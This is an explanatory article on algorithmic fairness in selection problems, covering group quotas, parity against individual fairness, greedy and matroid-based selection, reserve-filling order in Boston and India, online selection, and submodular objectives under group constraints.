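Group limits fix how many people come from each group, but not which people. The employer could satisfy 6/3/1 by giving C's only place to the applicant who scored 70 instead of the one who scored 83. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which someone picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against selecting that group in future. It also mentions a careless version, in which certain firms are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates and take less trouble to invite the strongest ones.

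Ignorance can have the same effect. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance. An organisation that recruits only economists can reach parity while missing the best people from the first culture. Parity for a whole group also does not guarantee parity for its subgroups.

If nobody belongs to two groups, an algorithm that maximizes the total score always takes each group's highest scorers, because swapping a lower scorer for a higher one from the same group raises the total without changing the number from each group. This avoids the worst of the unequal treatment, but people in different groups can still be treated unequally. In the best 6/3/1 selection, someone from A with a score of 86 misses out while someone from B with 82 gets an interview.

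Dwork and colleagues propose a different standard: similar people should receive similar treatment. They assume a distance d(x, y) that measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, and they require that the two people's chances of selection differ by no more than that distance (a Lipschitz condition). This rules out selection by score alone as well as group limits. When the employer selects by score alone, the applicant with 84 is certain of a place and the one with 83 has no chance, although their scores differ by only one point. To satisfy the condition, the employer would need a lottery that gives applicants with similar scores similar odds.

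Treating similar people similarly leads to parity when the groups contain similar people, and Dwork and colleagues work out how similar they must be. When the groups differ a great deal, the two requirements conflict. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a version of this for predictions. Unless the original predictions already satisfy parity, and given one further assumption, the most accurate predictions with parity cannot meet the Lipschitz condition, however loosely one sets it.

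Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise called fair affirmative action. They require parity, and they require similar treatment within each group but relax that requirement between groups. Their method matches members of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group, keeping the total distance between matched people as small as possible, and gives each person the same odds as their matches. One justification is that scores can miss potential that people had no chance to develop. On that view, C's strongest applicant should be treated as equal to A's strongest applicant, rather than to someone in A with the same score.

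Stronger candidates can lose out to weaker ones from their own group when groups overlap. Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, illustrate this with twelve candidates for a committee of four:

| | Scores of men | Scores of women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The committee must have two men, two women and at least one member from each ethnic group. The highest possible total score is 373, with both white men, the Black woman who scored 90 and the Asian woman who scored 86. It includes the highest-scoring men and white candidates, but leaves out the two highest-scoring women and the two highest-scoring Black candidates. A Black woman counts towards two minimums, which frees a place for a high scorer. The algorithm therefore favours people who count twice, even if they are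 not the highest scorers in either group.

Another permitted committee consists of a white man (99), a white woman (96), a Black man (91) and an Asian woman (86). It scores 372, one point less, and includes the top man, the top woman and the top white and Black candidates. Balancing moves some of the unfairness to groups that previously had none. The white man who scored 98 now has grounds for complaint, because a man who scored 91 was chosen over him.

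To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues divide the lowest score selected from a group by the highest score rejected from it. A low ratio means someone in the group was rejected despite scoring much higher than someone selected from it. They tested this on 5,110 people from a US medical survey, scored by the number of times they had sought care. The limits covered eight ethnic groups and two age groups. The ratio fell below 0.1 for some groups and was lowest for young people and American Indians. In a second dataset of 51 US computer science departments, scored by publications, the ratio was low for small departments and those in two southern regions.

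The proposed remedy is to raise the ratio of the worst-off group as far as possible, then that of the next worst, and so on, and to do the same for a second measure based on the total scores of the people selected and passed over. In the medical data, the group limits alone reduced the total score by 28–34%, and balancing reduced it by a further 1–7%. For the departments, the limits lowered the score by 11–20% and balancing by up to 9% more. Most of the loss therefore came from the limits, and distributing places more fairly within them added fairly little. However, white respondents in the medical survey did worse on the second measure, especially in the longer lists.

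### How much tolerance helps

The rules conflict most when they are exact. Parity within ten percentage points allows A up to seven places. Equal opportunity with the pass mark of 80, after rounding, allows seven or eight places for A, two or three for B, and none or one for C. Both rules accept seven places for A with either two for B and one for C, or three for B and none for C.

Two rules that can be satisfied together may still conflict with a third. If each group's share of the places must also be within ten percentage points of its share of the people served, A can have at most six places, and no selection satisfies all three rules. Allowing 7/2/1 would require a tolerance of 20 points, which would also allow 7/3/0, a selection with nobody from C.

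Kleinberg and colleagues similarly prove that scores can come close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. In the two-seat election, relaxing the gender rule at all means relaxing it by at least a whole seat, which amounts to dropping it.

Another reply is that the definitions naturally conflict because they address different moral questions. A qualified applicant wants to know whether equally qualified people from other groups had a better chance, whereas someone worried about exclusion may want to know why so few people from a group get in. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She considers parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Mathematics can show that an employer has to choose between two definitions, but the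 choice needs a moral argument, and that argument has been fiercest over parity.

### Is parity a goal worth having?

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reject parity and most other formal definitions as principles for designing algorithms. One of their main examples is screening for diabetes, which affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at low risk would have a pointless one.

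The general argument is that fairness depends on whether people on the borderline face the same standard in every group. Selection rates count everyone above the line, so they mainly reflect how risk or ability is distributed within each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for the people concerned violates parity.

That proof assumes that everyone who would benefit from a test can have one, which in hiring means that the employer can interview everybody worth interviewing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also simulate a million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. Under several fairness definitions, the college admits a class that is both less well prepared and less diverse than one it could have admitted. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves a similar result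 for equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates across groups among the qualified and among the unqualified.

This second criticism does not apply to parity, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge. When places are limited, the efficient policies are those with a separate cut-off score for each group, and a policy that satisfies parity can be one of them. Group limits also produce separate cut-offs. In the best 6/3/1 selection, the lowest selected scores are 88 for A, 82 for B and 83 for C.

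The remaining objection is that parity fixes the answer before anyone has compared the gains and losses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues want the employer to compare the available outcomes and choose openly. The highest possible total is 893 with nobody from C, 892 with one person, 886 with two and 870 with three. If the aim is to give someone from C an interview, 8/1/1 does so and lowers the total by one point. The 6/3/1 selection lowers it by six points and still includes only one person from C, although it gives B two extra places. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept that different standards for different groups can be justified, for example because a diverse student body benefits all students. They object to treating equal rates as the definition of fairness.

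Defenders of parity can argue that an interview differs from a blood test because nearly every applicant wants the interview, while a healthy person is better off without the test. When people compete for something they all want, a division isn't necessarily fair just because it produces a higher total.

Hertweck and colleagues, building on Binns, also defend parity with an argument about responsibility. Most people would agree that an employer should correct for a test that understates someone's ability, because the applicant is not to blame for the test. Applicants are not to blame for bad schools either, or for being too poor to take an unpaid internship. If the employer should correct for the test, it should also correct for these disadvantages, even though they have produced a real difference in ability. On this view, parity does disregard real differences, as critics say, but it is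 not a mistake to do so. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also defends parity in some cases where base rates differ, but warns that imposing it on an algorithm with too little information can lead to unfair treatment.

Parity also has practical advantages. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that anyone can check it from the decisions alone, whereas equal opportunity requires knowing how rejected people would have performed, which employers rarely learn. Parity guards against hidden discrimination too, since an algorithm that infers a person's group from an address or a hobby still has to select each group at the same rate.

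Hertweck and colleagues do not think that past injustice determines whether groups should be selected at equal rates, and they give a counterexample in each direction. In the first, poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies have a serious disease. A perfect test identifies who needs an expensive treatment with unpleasant side effects. Equal treatment rates would leave a sick child untreated or treat a healthy one, and nobody would gain, so parity is wrong despite the injustice. In the second, rescue drones can save more people per flight in a crowded city than in the suburbs, where most members of another group live by choice. No injustice caused this difference, but Hertweck and colleagues think both groups should have similar chances of rescue, even if fewer people are saved overall.

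The interview list is more like the flood example than the disease example, because everyone wants a place and there are too few. But job applicants, unlike people in a flood, differ in ways that legitimately matter to the decision. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) takes the middle position that parity would arise naturally in a world where opportunities did not depend on sex or race, but that it has serious flaws as a rule for the world we live in.

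Critics and defenders may still agree when interviewing someone from C means passing over an applicant who scored only one point higher. If C's best applicant had scored 40, someone who judges by results would probably refuse to interview them, while a defender of parity would have to argue that the score was wrong, or that correcting the injustice behind it justified giving up that many points.

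## How does an algorithm find the best selection within the limits?

Once the employer has chosen its limits, finding the best selection is easy if the groups don't overlap and the objective is additive. (Later sections drop both conditions.) If the limits fix an exact number for each group, as 6/3/1 does, the software takes the six highest scorers from A, the three highest from B and the highest from C. If the limits are ranges, it must also determine how many people to take from each group. There are only 66 ways to divide ten places among three groups, so the software could try them all, but there are 92,378 ways to divide them among ten groups. A better method goes down the list of scores once, without revising earlier choices.

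### Taking the next applicant who still fits

Computer scientists call this method greedy, because at each step it takes the highest scorer available. Its one precaution is to refuse anyone who would make it impossible to fill the remaining places within the limits. Call a partial selection completable if adding people can turn it into a permitted selection, and write t_c for the number of people it already contains from group c. El Halabi, Mitrović and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization*, show that a partial selection is completable exactly when

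t_c ≤ u_c for every group c, and Σ_c max(t_c, ℓ_c) ≤ k.

The sum is the number of places already filled plus the number still needed to bring every group up to its minimum. If it exceeds k, the employer has too few places to meet every minimum.

Before anyone is selected, every t_c is zero, and the test only requires the minimums to add up to no more than k. This is one of the three checks in the first section that determine whether any selection can meet the limits. If the maximums and group sizes allow fewer than k people in total, the greedy method stops early, as would any other method. El Halabi and colleagues point out that every completable selection with no room for another person has the same size.

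With limits of exactly 6/3/1, the software first takes the applicants who scored 95, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88. Six of them are from A, which has now reached its maximum, so the software refuses A's 86 and 85. It then takes B's 84, C's 83 and B's 82. The total falls from 893 to 887. (What the six lost points say about quality is a question for a later section.)

In that run only the upper bounds mattered. Suppose instead that the employer wants at least two people from each group and sets no maximum. The first seven people selected are the same, six from A and one from B. The sum is now 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, so the three remaining places must go to one person from B and two from C. The software skips A's 86 and 85, since either would raise the sum to 11. It takes B's 84 and C's 83, skips the next three (82, 81 and 80), and takes C's 79. The result is the same 6/2/2 selection as in the earlier section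 on diversity rules.

The software needs only a count for each group and one running sum, so each decision is quick however long the list is. Stoyanovich and colleagues had already published an equivalent version, which tracks the "slack", the number of places not reserved for any group. With ten places and a minimum of two for each of three groups, the slack is four. An applicant whose group is below its minimum takes a reserved place. Anyone else takes an unreserved place, if one is left and their group is below its maximum, and the slack falls by one.

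The method never checks anyone who scored lower than the last person it selects. It may still have to check the whole list if a group's members are all at the bottom. This was uncommon, especially for small selections, when Stoyanovich and colleagues ran the method on lists of astronauts, billionaires and people with popular Wikipedia pages.

### Why the greedy method is optimal here

Greedy methods often fail because one early choice can block two good later ones. Suppose an employer with two places wants at most one person from each group and at most one from each office. The candidates are a northern member of group A who scored 95, a southern member of A who scored 93 and a northern member of group B who scored 91. The greedy method picks the candidate who scored 95 and then can't take anyone else, although the other two would have made a permitted pair. El Halabi and colleagues (2024)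 note that a computer can still find the best total quickly when group limits are combined with a second rule of this kind, but it needs a more elaborate method.

With one set of separate groups, the greedy method can't get stuck in this way, because the completable selections form a matroid. A matroid is a family of sets, containing at least one set, with two properties:

- If a set is in the family, so is every smaller set made by removing members from it.
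- If X and Y are both in the family and Y has more members, then at least one member of Y who is not in X can join X, and the enlarged set is also in the family.

The permitted selections lack the first property, because removing the only person from C turns a permitted 6/3/1 selection into one that breaks C's minimum. The smaller selection is still completable, so the proof uses completable selections instead.

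El Halabi and colleagues prove that these form a matroid. Their proof swaps members between full selections, but counting places also shows why the second property holds. Since Y is larger than X, at least one group has more members in Y than in X. If such a group is still below its minimum in X, one of its members from Y can join X and take a promised place, which leaves the sum in the completion test unchanged.

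Otherwise, X already meets the minimum for every group with more members in Y than in X. Each extra person in Y from these groups adds one to Y's sum, and each person Y lacks from the other groups lowers it by at most one. Y has more people overall, so its sum must be higher than X's. Y's sum is at most k, so X's is below k, and X has room for one of those extra people. Adding that person doesn't exceed an upper bound in either case, because Y is within the bounds and X has fewer people than Y from the group in question.

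It follows that no permitted selection has a higher total than the greedy one. Suppose the greedy selection and a rival are each listed from highest score to lowest, and the rival's fifth member is the first to score higher than the greedy selection's member in the same position. The greedy selection's first four members and the rival's first five are both completable sets, so one of the rival's five could join the greedy four. That person scored higher than the greedy selection's fifth member, so the software must have considered them earlier and rejected them because they didn't fit. But by the first property, someone who doesn't fit a small selection won't fit a larger one that contains it, so that person couldn't join the greedy four. This contradiction means the rival can't have the higher score in fifth place, and the same argument works for every other position.

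This also proves that the greedy selection's best member scores at least as high as any rival selection's best, its second-best at least as high as any rival's second-best, and so on. The result therefore depends only on the applicants' order. If the employer doubted that a gap of two points meant twice as much as a gap of one, it could replace the scores with ranks and interview the same ten people. Elections can use the method too. Celis and colleagues show that the best committee is quick to find when groups don't overlap and each voter names one favourite, since a committee's score is then the sum of its members' votes.

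The employer can also explain the outcome to applicants by publishing the lowest successful score in each group. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), an account of how economists have redesigned school admissions and similar systems, authorities around the world announce school and college places through cut-off scores. A rejected applicant can use the group cut-offs to check that nobody from the same group was selected with a lower score.

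### Reserved places and open places

Schools and governments usually call lower bounds reserved places. A natural procedure gives each group's reserved places to its highest scorers, then fills the open places by score from everyone left, subject to any maximums. When groups don't overlap, this produces the same selection as the greedy method. With two places reserved for each group, the reserved places go to the people who scored 95 and 93 in A, 91 and 84 in B, and 83 and 79 in C. The four open places go to those who scored 92, 90, 89 and 88, so the same ten people are selected as before.

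Filling the open places first gives a different result. The table shows how many places group B gets in total when the employer reserves places only for that group.

| Places reserved for B | B's total if reserved places come first | B's total if open places come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

Without any reservation, B gets two places, for the applicants who scored 91 and 84. If the employer reserves two places for B and fills them first, the same two applicants take them and A wins all eight open places, so the reservation changes nothing. If the employer fills the open places first, the B applicant with 91 wins one on score and those with 84 and 82 take the reserved places, which gives B three. In this pool, with two or more reserved places, filling the open places first gives B as many places as reserving one more and filling the reserved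 places first.

*Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) calls a reserve that is filled first a "minimum guarantee" and one that is filled last "over-and-above". It credits the legal scholar Marc Galanter with some of the first thorough work on the difference. Only the minimum guarantee is a lower bound in the sense used so far. Under an over-and-above reserve, B's total is the number of open places it wins plus the number reserved, so it depends on the scores and can't be written as a fixed ℓ in advance.

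Boston's public schools confused the two for more than a decade. From 1999, half the seats at each school gave priority to children from the surrounding "walk zone", as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and of free choice. Lottery numbers ordered children with equal priority. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) compared the actual assignments with those that would have resulted if no seats had carried the priority. Only 3% of applicants in the main entry year for elementary school, and 1% in sixth grade, would have received a different assignment.

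The schools had been filling the walk-zone seats first. Local children with good lottery numbers took those seats, although many of them would have won an open seat anyway, and the local children left to compete for the open seats tended to have worse numbers. Filling the open seats first, with the same number of reserved seats, would have raised the number of children at walk-zone schools by 8.2% in that entry year. This is almost three quarters of the difference between applying the priority to no seats and applying it to all seats. After these findings entered the public debate, Boston abolished the walk-zone priority. The later version of the paper, *Reserve Design* by Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), concludes that the order of filling matters about as much as the size of the reserve.

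Dur and colleagues also prove that moving a school's walk-zone seats later in the order, or adding more of them, never reduces the number of local children at that school. Across a whole city, however, adding walk-zone seats can reduce the number of pupils at schools in their own walk zones. In an example with four schools and eight pupils, turning one open seat into a walk-zone seat lowers that number from six to five, because a pupil who loses a seat at one school can displace others elsewhere. An employer filling a single interview list doesn't face this problem.

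India instead fills the open places first. Its public institutions reserve places for groups such as the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) describes the rule: an institution fills its open places from all applicants by score, and then fills each group's reserved places from the group's remaining members. A member of a reserved group who wins an open place therefore doesn't use up one of the group's reserved places. The paper proves that the rule is the only one that meets this condition, respects the order of scores within each group, and leaves no place empty while an eligible applicant remains. When one person can qualify for two kinds of reserved place, the order of filling the reserves also matters, as *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary* (2021) shows for India.

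The choice between the two orders should depend on the purpose of the reserve. A minimum guarantee is enough if the employer wants to be sure that some members of B are interviewed, though it has no effect when enough of them would be interviewed anyway. But if the employer wants to give chances to members of B who would otherwise miss out, the guarantee can fail completely, as it did in Boston. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 participants in an American survey panel to choose between such policies and found that misunderstanding of the difference was widespread. This can lead people to support policies that do little for their own interests.

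### When applicants arrive one at a time

Everything so far assumes that the employer can see all 100 scores before choosing. Often it has to answer each applicant immediately, because strong candidates take other offers if they are kept waiting. A simple version of this is the secretary problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. An employer wants to hire the best of a known number of candidates, who arrive in random order, and must accept or reject each on the spot. The optimal strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% (a fraction 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718) and then accept the first candidate who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37% of the time.

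Stoyanovich and colleagues extend the strategy to several places with group limits. Their algorithm runs one search for each group's minimum and another for the slack:

1. It rejects the first n_c/e applicants from each group, where n_c is the group's size, and remembers the ℓ_c highest scores among them as marks to beat.
2. After that, while the group is below its minimum, it accepts any member who beats the lowest remaining mark, and then crosses that mark off.
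3. If the group has only as many applicants left as it still needs, the algorithm accepts all of them, whatever their scores.
4. For the slack, it sets marks in the same way from the first 1/e of all applicants. It then accepts anyone who beats the lowest of these marks and whose group is below its maximum.
5. If only as many eligible applicants are left as there are empty places, it accepts them all.

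Limits of 6/3/1 leave no slack, and the employer rejects the first 22 applicants from A, the first 11 from B and the first three from C. C's best applicant, who scores 83, has a 30% chance of being among those three. If so, nobody else from C can beat the mark, and the place goes to the last applicant from C to arrive. Overall, the applicant with 83 gets the place about 40% of the time.

The algorithm is certain to meet the limits if the employer knows how many people from each group will apply, which is realistic when applicants state their group in advance. Its guarantee on scores is much weaker. Stoyanovich and colleagues apply a theorem about choosing several candidates without group limits to each group separately, and conclude that the average total is at least 1/e of the best possible total. They extend this to the slack without a separate proof. For the interview list, where the best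 possible total is 887 points, that means an average of at least 326, which ten applicants scoring 33 each would meet.

In practice the algorithm does far better, especially with a waiting list. The employer keeps the best applicants seen so far from each group, up to the group's maximum, u_c, and stops once it has seen enough strong ones. It then runs the ordinary greedy method on the people it has kept. This method loses points only by stopping early. If the employer waited for the last applicant, it would always find the best selection, because everyone in that selection is among their group's top u_c scorers.

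Stoyanovich and colleagues tested both versions on the 400 richest Americans, 27 of them women. In each of 100 random orders, each version tried to select the two women and two men with the highest total wealth. The waiting-list version often matched the best possible selection. The version without a waiting list did reasonably well, but its results varied widely when it reached the end of the list and had to accept whoever was left. Both versions often did about as well when the researchers cut the initial rejection period to a quarter or a sixteenth of its usual length.

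The experiment most relevant to fairness used 10,000 artificial candidates in two equal groups, with every member of the first group scoring below every member of the second. Half the places had to go to each group. When the algorithm required everyone to beat the same marks, nobody from the lower-scoring group could, so that group's places went to the last of its members to arrive, however weak they were. The selection met the limits but passed over the group's best candidates. Setting separate marks for each group solved the problem. An employer who assesses candidates one at a time against the same standard, then fills a group's unfilled places at the end, may therefore pick needlessly weak candidates from the group the limits are meant to help.

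Chance also affects small groups more. When the lower-scoring group made up 10% of the candidates instead of half, the quality of selections made without a waiting list varied about four times as much (a variance of 0.080 compared with 0.019).

Later research has studied fairness among the people choosing. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics department whose hiring board is half theorists and half applied mathematicians. The board sees six applicants one at a time and must hire two. Hiring the two with the highest total ratings would satisfy only the applied mathematicians. The paper studies whether a board that must decide on each applicant immediately can guarantee extended justified representation, a rule that gives large groups of like-minded voters representation in proportion to their size.

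Earlier work showed that a board can come close if its members only approve or disapprove of each applicant. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin prove that this is no longer possible when members give ratings. In one of their examples, the board has as many members as places to fill, so each member alone deserves one place. Each of the first applicants pleases a different member and nobody else. The board has to hire them all, because those members might not get anyone better. Then a series of applicants whom everyone likes arrives, but no places are left. The members' loss compared with what they could have had can be arbitrarily large.

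Group limits avoid this problem because the employer knows from the start how many places it must give each group and can reserve them. What a voting bloc is entitled to depends on which applicants turn up, and the board learns that only when the last one has arrived. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin therefore give up the guarantee and propose rules that balance the blocs less strictly. In their experiments, an online version of the Method of Equal Shares performed most consistently. The method gives every voter an equal budget to spend on candidates, and this version also lets voters overspend slightly.

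## What if the value of a selection is more than the sum of its members?

Adding up scores treats each interviewee's value as independent of who else is on the list, which is often wrong. An employer with two tax lawyers on its list gains less from adding a third than from adding its first statistician.

Suppose the employer has two places, one for group A and one for group B, and wants the two people to have as many different skills between them as possible. Three applicants remain.

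| Applicant | Skills |
|---|---|
| Group A, score 95 | Accounting, design, law, sales |
| Group A, score 93 | Accounting, law, software |
| Group B, score 91 | Design, sales, statistics |

If the employer adds up the number of skills each person has, the applicants with 95 and 91 have seven and those with 93 and 91 have six. But both applicants in the first pair know design and sales, so the employer would wrongly choose that pair, which covers only five different skills, over the second, which covers six.

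The number of skills covered is a submodular objective. Write f(S) for the value of a selection S. If X is part of a larger selection Y, and e is someone outside Y, then

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

A newcomer adds at least as much to the smaller selection as to the larger one. B's applicant adds three skills to an empty list but only one, statistics, to a list that already includes the applicant with 95. Under an additive objective, a newcomer always adds the same amount to both selections. Skill coverage is also monotone, meaning that adding a person never lowers the value. Researchers use objectives like this to choose documents for a summary or films to recommend.

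### When the only other rule is the number of places

The greedy method from the last section still works, though imperfectly, if the software chooses applicants by how much each would add to the value instead of by score. In the example, it takes the applicant with 95, then has to take B's applicant, and ends with five skills instead of six.

The greedy method can do worse. Suppose we must pick one candidate from each of two groups, A and B. One candidate from A has eleven skills, another from A has ten different ones, and B's only candidate has ten of the first eleven. The greedy method takes the candidate with eleven skills, and B's candidate then adds nothing, so the pair has eleven skills. The best allowed pair has twenty. Marshall Fisher and others proved in 1978 that with rules of this kind the greedy method always reaches at least half the best value.

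Without group limits, the guarantee is higher. Suppose there are ten places and the best possible value is 100. Adding all ten members of the best selection to any partial list would bring its value to at least 100, so at least one of them would close at least a tenth of the remaining gap to 100 alone. The gap therefore shrinks by at least a tenth with each place filled, and after ten places it is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original size. With more places, this figure rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, so the guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

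Group limits break this argument, because the person who would close a tenth of the gap may belong to a group that is already full. A method called continuous greedy gets round the problem by raising people's probabilities of selection gradually:

1. Everyone starts with a probability of zero.
2. The software works out how much each applicant would add, on average, to a selection drawn at random with the current probabilities.
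3. It treats these gains as scores and finds the best permitted selection for them, which is the easy additive problem from the last section.
4. It raises the probability of everyone in that selection by one percentage point, then returns to step 2.

After 100 rounds the probabilities are an average of 100 permitted selections. In each round the software could have chosen the best selection, so each round closes roughly a hundredth of the remaining gap to that selection's value, and about 37% of the original gap is left at the end. The software then turns the average into a single selection by swapping members one for one between the 100 selections, without lowering the expected value. These swaps are possible because the completable selections form a matroid, as El Halabi and colleagues showed in 2020. Adding members to a completable selection to meet the lower bounds doesn't reduce its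 value, because a monotone value never falls when members are added.

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi had already obtained the 63% guarantee for committees with group limits. Even without groups, no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P equals NP. The 63% is measured against the best selection that meets the limits, which may be worth less than the best selection overall.

Lower bounds do weaken the guarantee if adding someone can reduce the value, for example because the employer deducts points for every pair of near-identical CVs. The best guarantee that El Halabi and colleagues gave in 2024 for such objectives depends on the share of each group that the limits require in the selection. With 6/3/1, the limits require a tenth of every group, so the guarantee is 0.401 × 0.9, or about 36% of the best value. They also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

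A selection's value can also depend on criteria whose weights are undecided. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Happiness Maximizing Sets under Group Fairness Constraints*, consider a law school that hasn't decided how to weight test scores against grades. For each possible weighting, they divide the highest combined score among the selected applicants by the highest in the whole pool. The selection's value is the lowest of these ratios.

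In an example by Zheng and colleagues with four men and four women, the best selection of two is two men, with a value of 0.9846. This is the ratio in the worst case, a school that looks only at grades: the better of the two men has an average of 3.83, and the best applicant has 3.89. Requiring one man and one woman lowers the value only to 0.9834. The ratio is submodular for a single weighting, but the lowest ratio over all weightings is not. With more than two criteria, Zheng and colleagues therefore approximate the problem with a finite set of weightings.

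### The smallest selection that is good enough

An employer may care less about filling exactly ten places than about covering enough skills with as few interviews as possible. Chen, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Submodular Cover*, let the user set a target for the value and look for the smallest selection that reaches it. Since nobody knows the size in advance, the limits are shares of the selection:

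p_c·|S| ≤ |S ∩ V_c| ≤ q_c·|S| for every group c.

The software tries a size, searches for the most valuable fair selection of that size, and raises the size by a fixed percentage until the value reaches a target. But an algorithm that guarantees 63% of the best value may reach only 63% of the target. Chen and colleagues therefore let it select more people than the size being tried, and multiply every group's limits by the same factor to keep the groups' shares fair.

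To come within a fraction ε of the target, the simpler algorithms may need to select about 1/ε times as many people as the smallest fair selection. With a slower version based on continuous greedy, the multiple grows only with ln(1/ε), which matches the best result without fairness limits. When ε falls from 10% to 1%, 1/ε rises from 10 to 100, while ln(1/ε) rises from 2.3 to 4.6.

They tested the simpler algorithms on 5,000 users of the streaming site Twitch, who between them spoke six languages. The aim was to choose a few users whose contacts covered a target number of people. With a target of 2,400 and no fairness limits, over 80% of the chosen users spoke English. The fair selections were much more balanced but larger. *Bicriteria Algorithms for Submodular Cover with Partition and Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Chen and Crawford, 2026) describes an algorithm that adds people in blocks,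 each of which respects the groups' shares. It achieves the logarithmic guarantee with far fewer evaluations of the objective, and in the paper's experiments it produced smaller and better balanced selections than the 2025 algorithms.

### When there is a second rule

Suppose the employer also wants at most one person from each of its offices. These caps form a matroid of their own. If the employer sets only upper bounds on the groups, a fast algorithm can still guarantee almost half the best value, but lower bounds are much harder to handle.

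Ten places might have to be filled by exactly one person from each of ten groups and one from each of ten offices. We can draw the offices as ten dots on the left, the groups as ten dots on the right, and each applicant as a line from their office to their group. A permitted selection is then a set of ten lines that touches every dot exactly once, which mathematicians call a perfect matching. A promising list of six people may be impossible to extend to a perfect matching, and the sets that can be extended no longer form a matroid.

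The additive problem stays easy with a second rule like this, as noted in the last section, but with a submodular objective the usual method of averaging and then rounding fails. El Halabi and colleagues construct pools of n applicants with about √n perfect matchings, each worth 1. The average of these matchings has a calculated value of about √n, but no rounding method can turn it into a selection worth more than 1.

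Researchers therefore relaxed the lower bounds. El Halabi and colleagues require the limits to hold only on average over many runs, which restores the 63% guarantee. A similar compromise is useful when groups overlap. A single run can still fall below a minimum or exceed a maximum. With three groups, their guarantee for a single run allows a miss of about 23% if the limit is 100 people but about 95% if it is six, so the guarantee is nearly useless for a short interview list.

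*Fairness in Streaming Submodular Maximization over a Matroid Constraint* (2023) instead allows the algorithm to halve each lower bound, rounding down. The algorithm finds a selection that meets all the limits, splits it in half, extends each half with people who add value, and keeps the better result. In the ordinary setting, where the software can store the whole pool, this guarantees almost a quarter of the best value. But an employer who asked for 6/3/1 could be sure of only three people from A, one from B and none from C.

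That paper mainly concerns streaming, where an algorithm reads a long list once or twice and can remember only a small part of it. It proves that no such algorithm can reliably determine in one reading whether a permitted selection exists, even if the algorithm may halve the minimums and ignore the maximums.

### Trading value for fairness one path at a time

Mahabadi and colleagues let the user choose how much of each lower bound to give up. The user sets ε between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works as follows:

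1. It finds the largest selection that meets every rule, ignoring value. Call this the fair set.
2. It finds a selection of high value that meets the upper bounds and the office rule, ignoring the lower bounds. Call this the valuable set. A search that keeps making small improvements guarantees 49.9% of the best value possible under those rules.
3. It counts how many members each group lacks in the valuable set compared with the fair set, and adds these numbers up. Call the total d.
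4. It finds d exchange paths. Each path is a list of people to add and drop that gives one of the groups lacking members one more person, without breaking the upper bounds or the office rule. Nobody appears on two paths.
5. It picks a path at random, makes the changes and works out the paths again.
6. It stops after (1 − ε)d rounds. If this isn't a whole number, it rounds up or down at random so that the average is right.

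The two-office example from the last section shows what a path looks like. Suppose the valuable set contains only the northern member of A who scored 95, and the fair set contains the southern member of A with 93 and the northern member of B with 91. The valuable set lacks a member of B. Adding B's applicant would put two northerners on the list, so the southern member of A replaces the applicant with 95. This path makes the selection one person larger. Other paths keep the size the same by taking a place from a group that has more members in the valuable set than in the fair set.

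Each missing place has its own path, and the software chooses among the paths with equal probability. By the end, it has filled any given missing place with probability 1 − ε. A group with a lower bound of ℓ therefore gets at least (1 − ε)ℓ members on average. The upper bounds and the office rule hold in every run.

The value falls gradually because no two paths share a person. If there are ten paths, removing the people on one of them lowers the value by at most a tenth on average, and adding people never lowers it. With d = 10 and ε = 0.5, the five rounds preserve at least 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 1/2 of the value. In general, at least a fraction ε remains, so the guarantee is 0.499·ε of the best value.

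| ε | Guaranteed share of each lower bound, on average | Guaranteed share of the best value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 40% |

These values look poor partly because Mahabadi and colleagues compare the result with the best selection that ignores the lower bounds. By that standard, a large loss can be unavoidable. Suppose the northern member of A is worth 1, and the southern member of A and the northern member of B are worth nothing. The employer can interview someone from B only by giving up the one valuable applicant. A procedure that includes B in 80% of runs therefore keeps at most 20% of the value on average.

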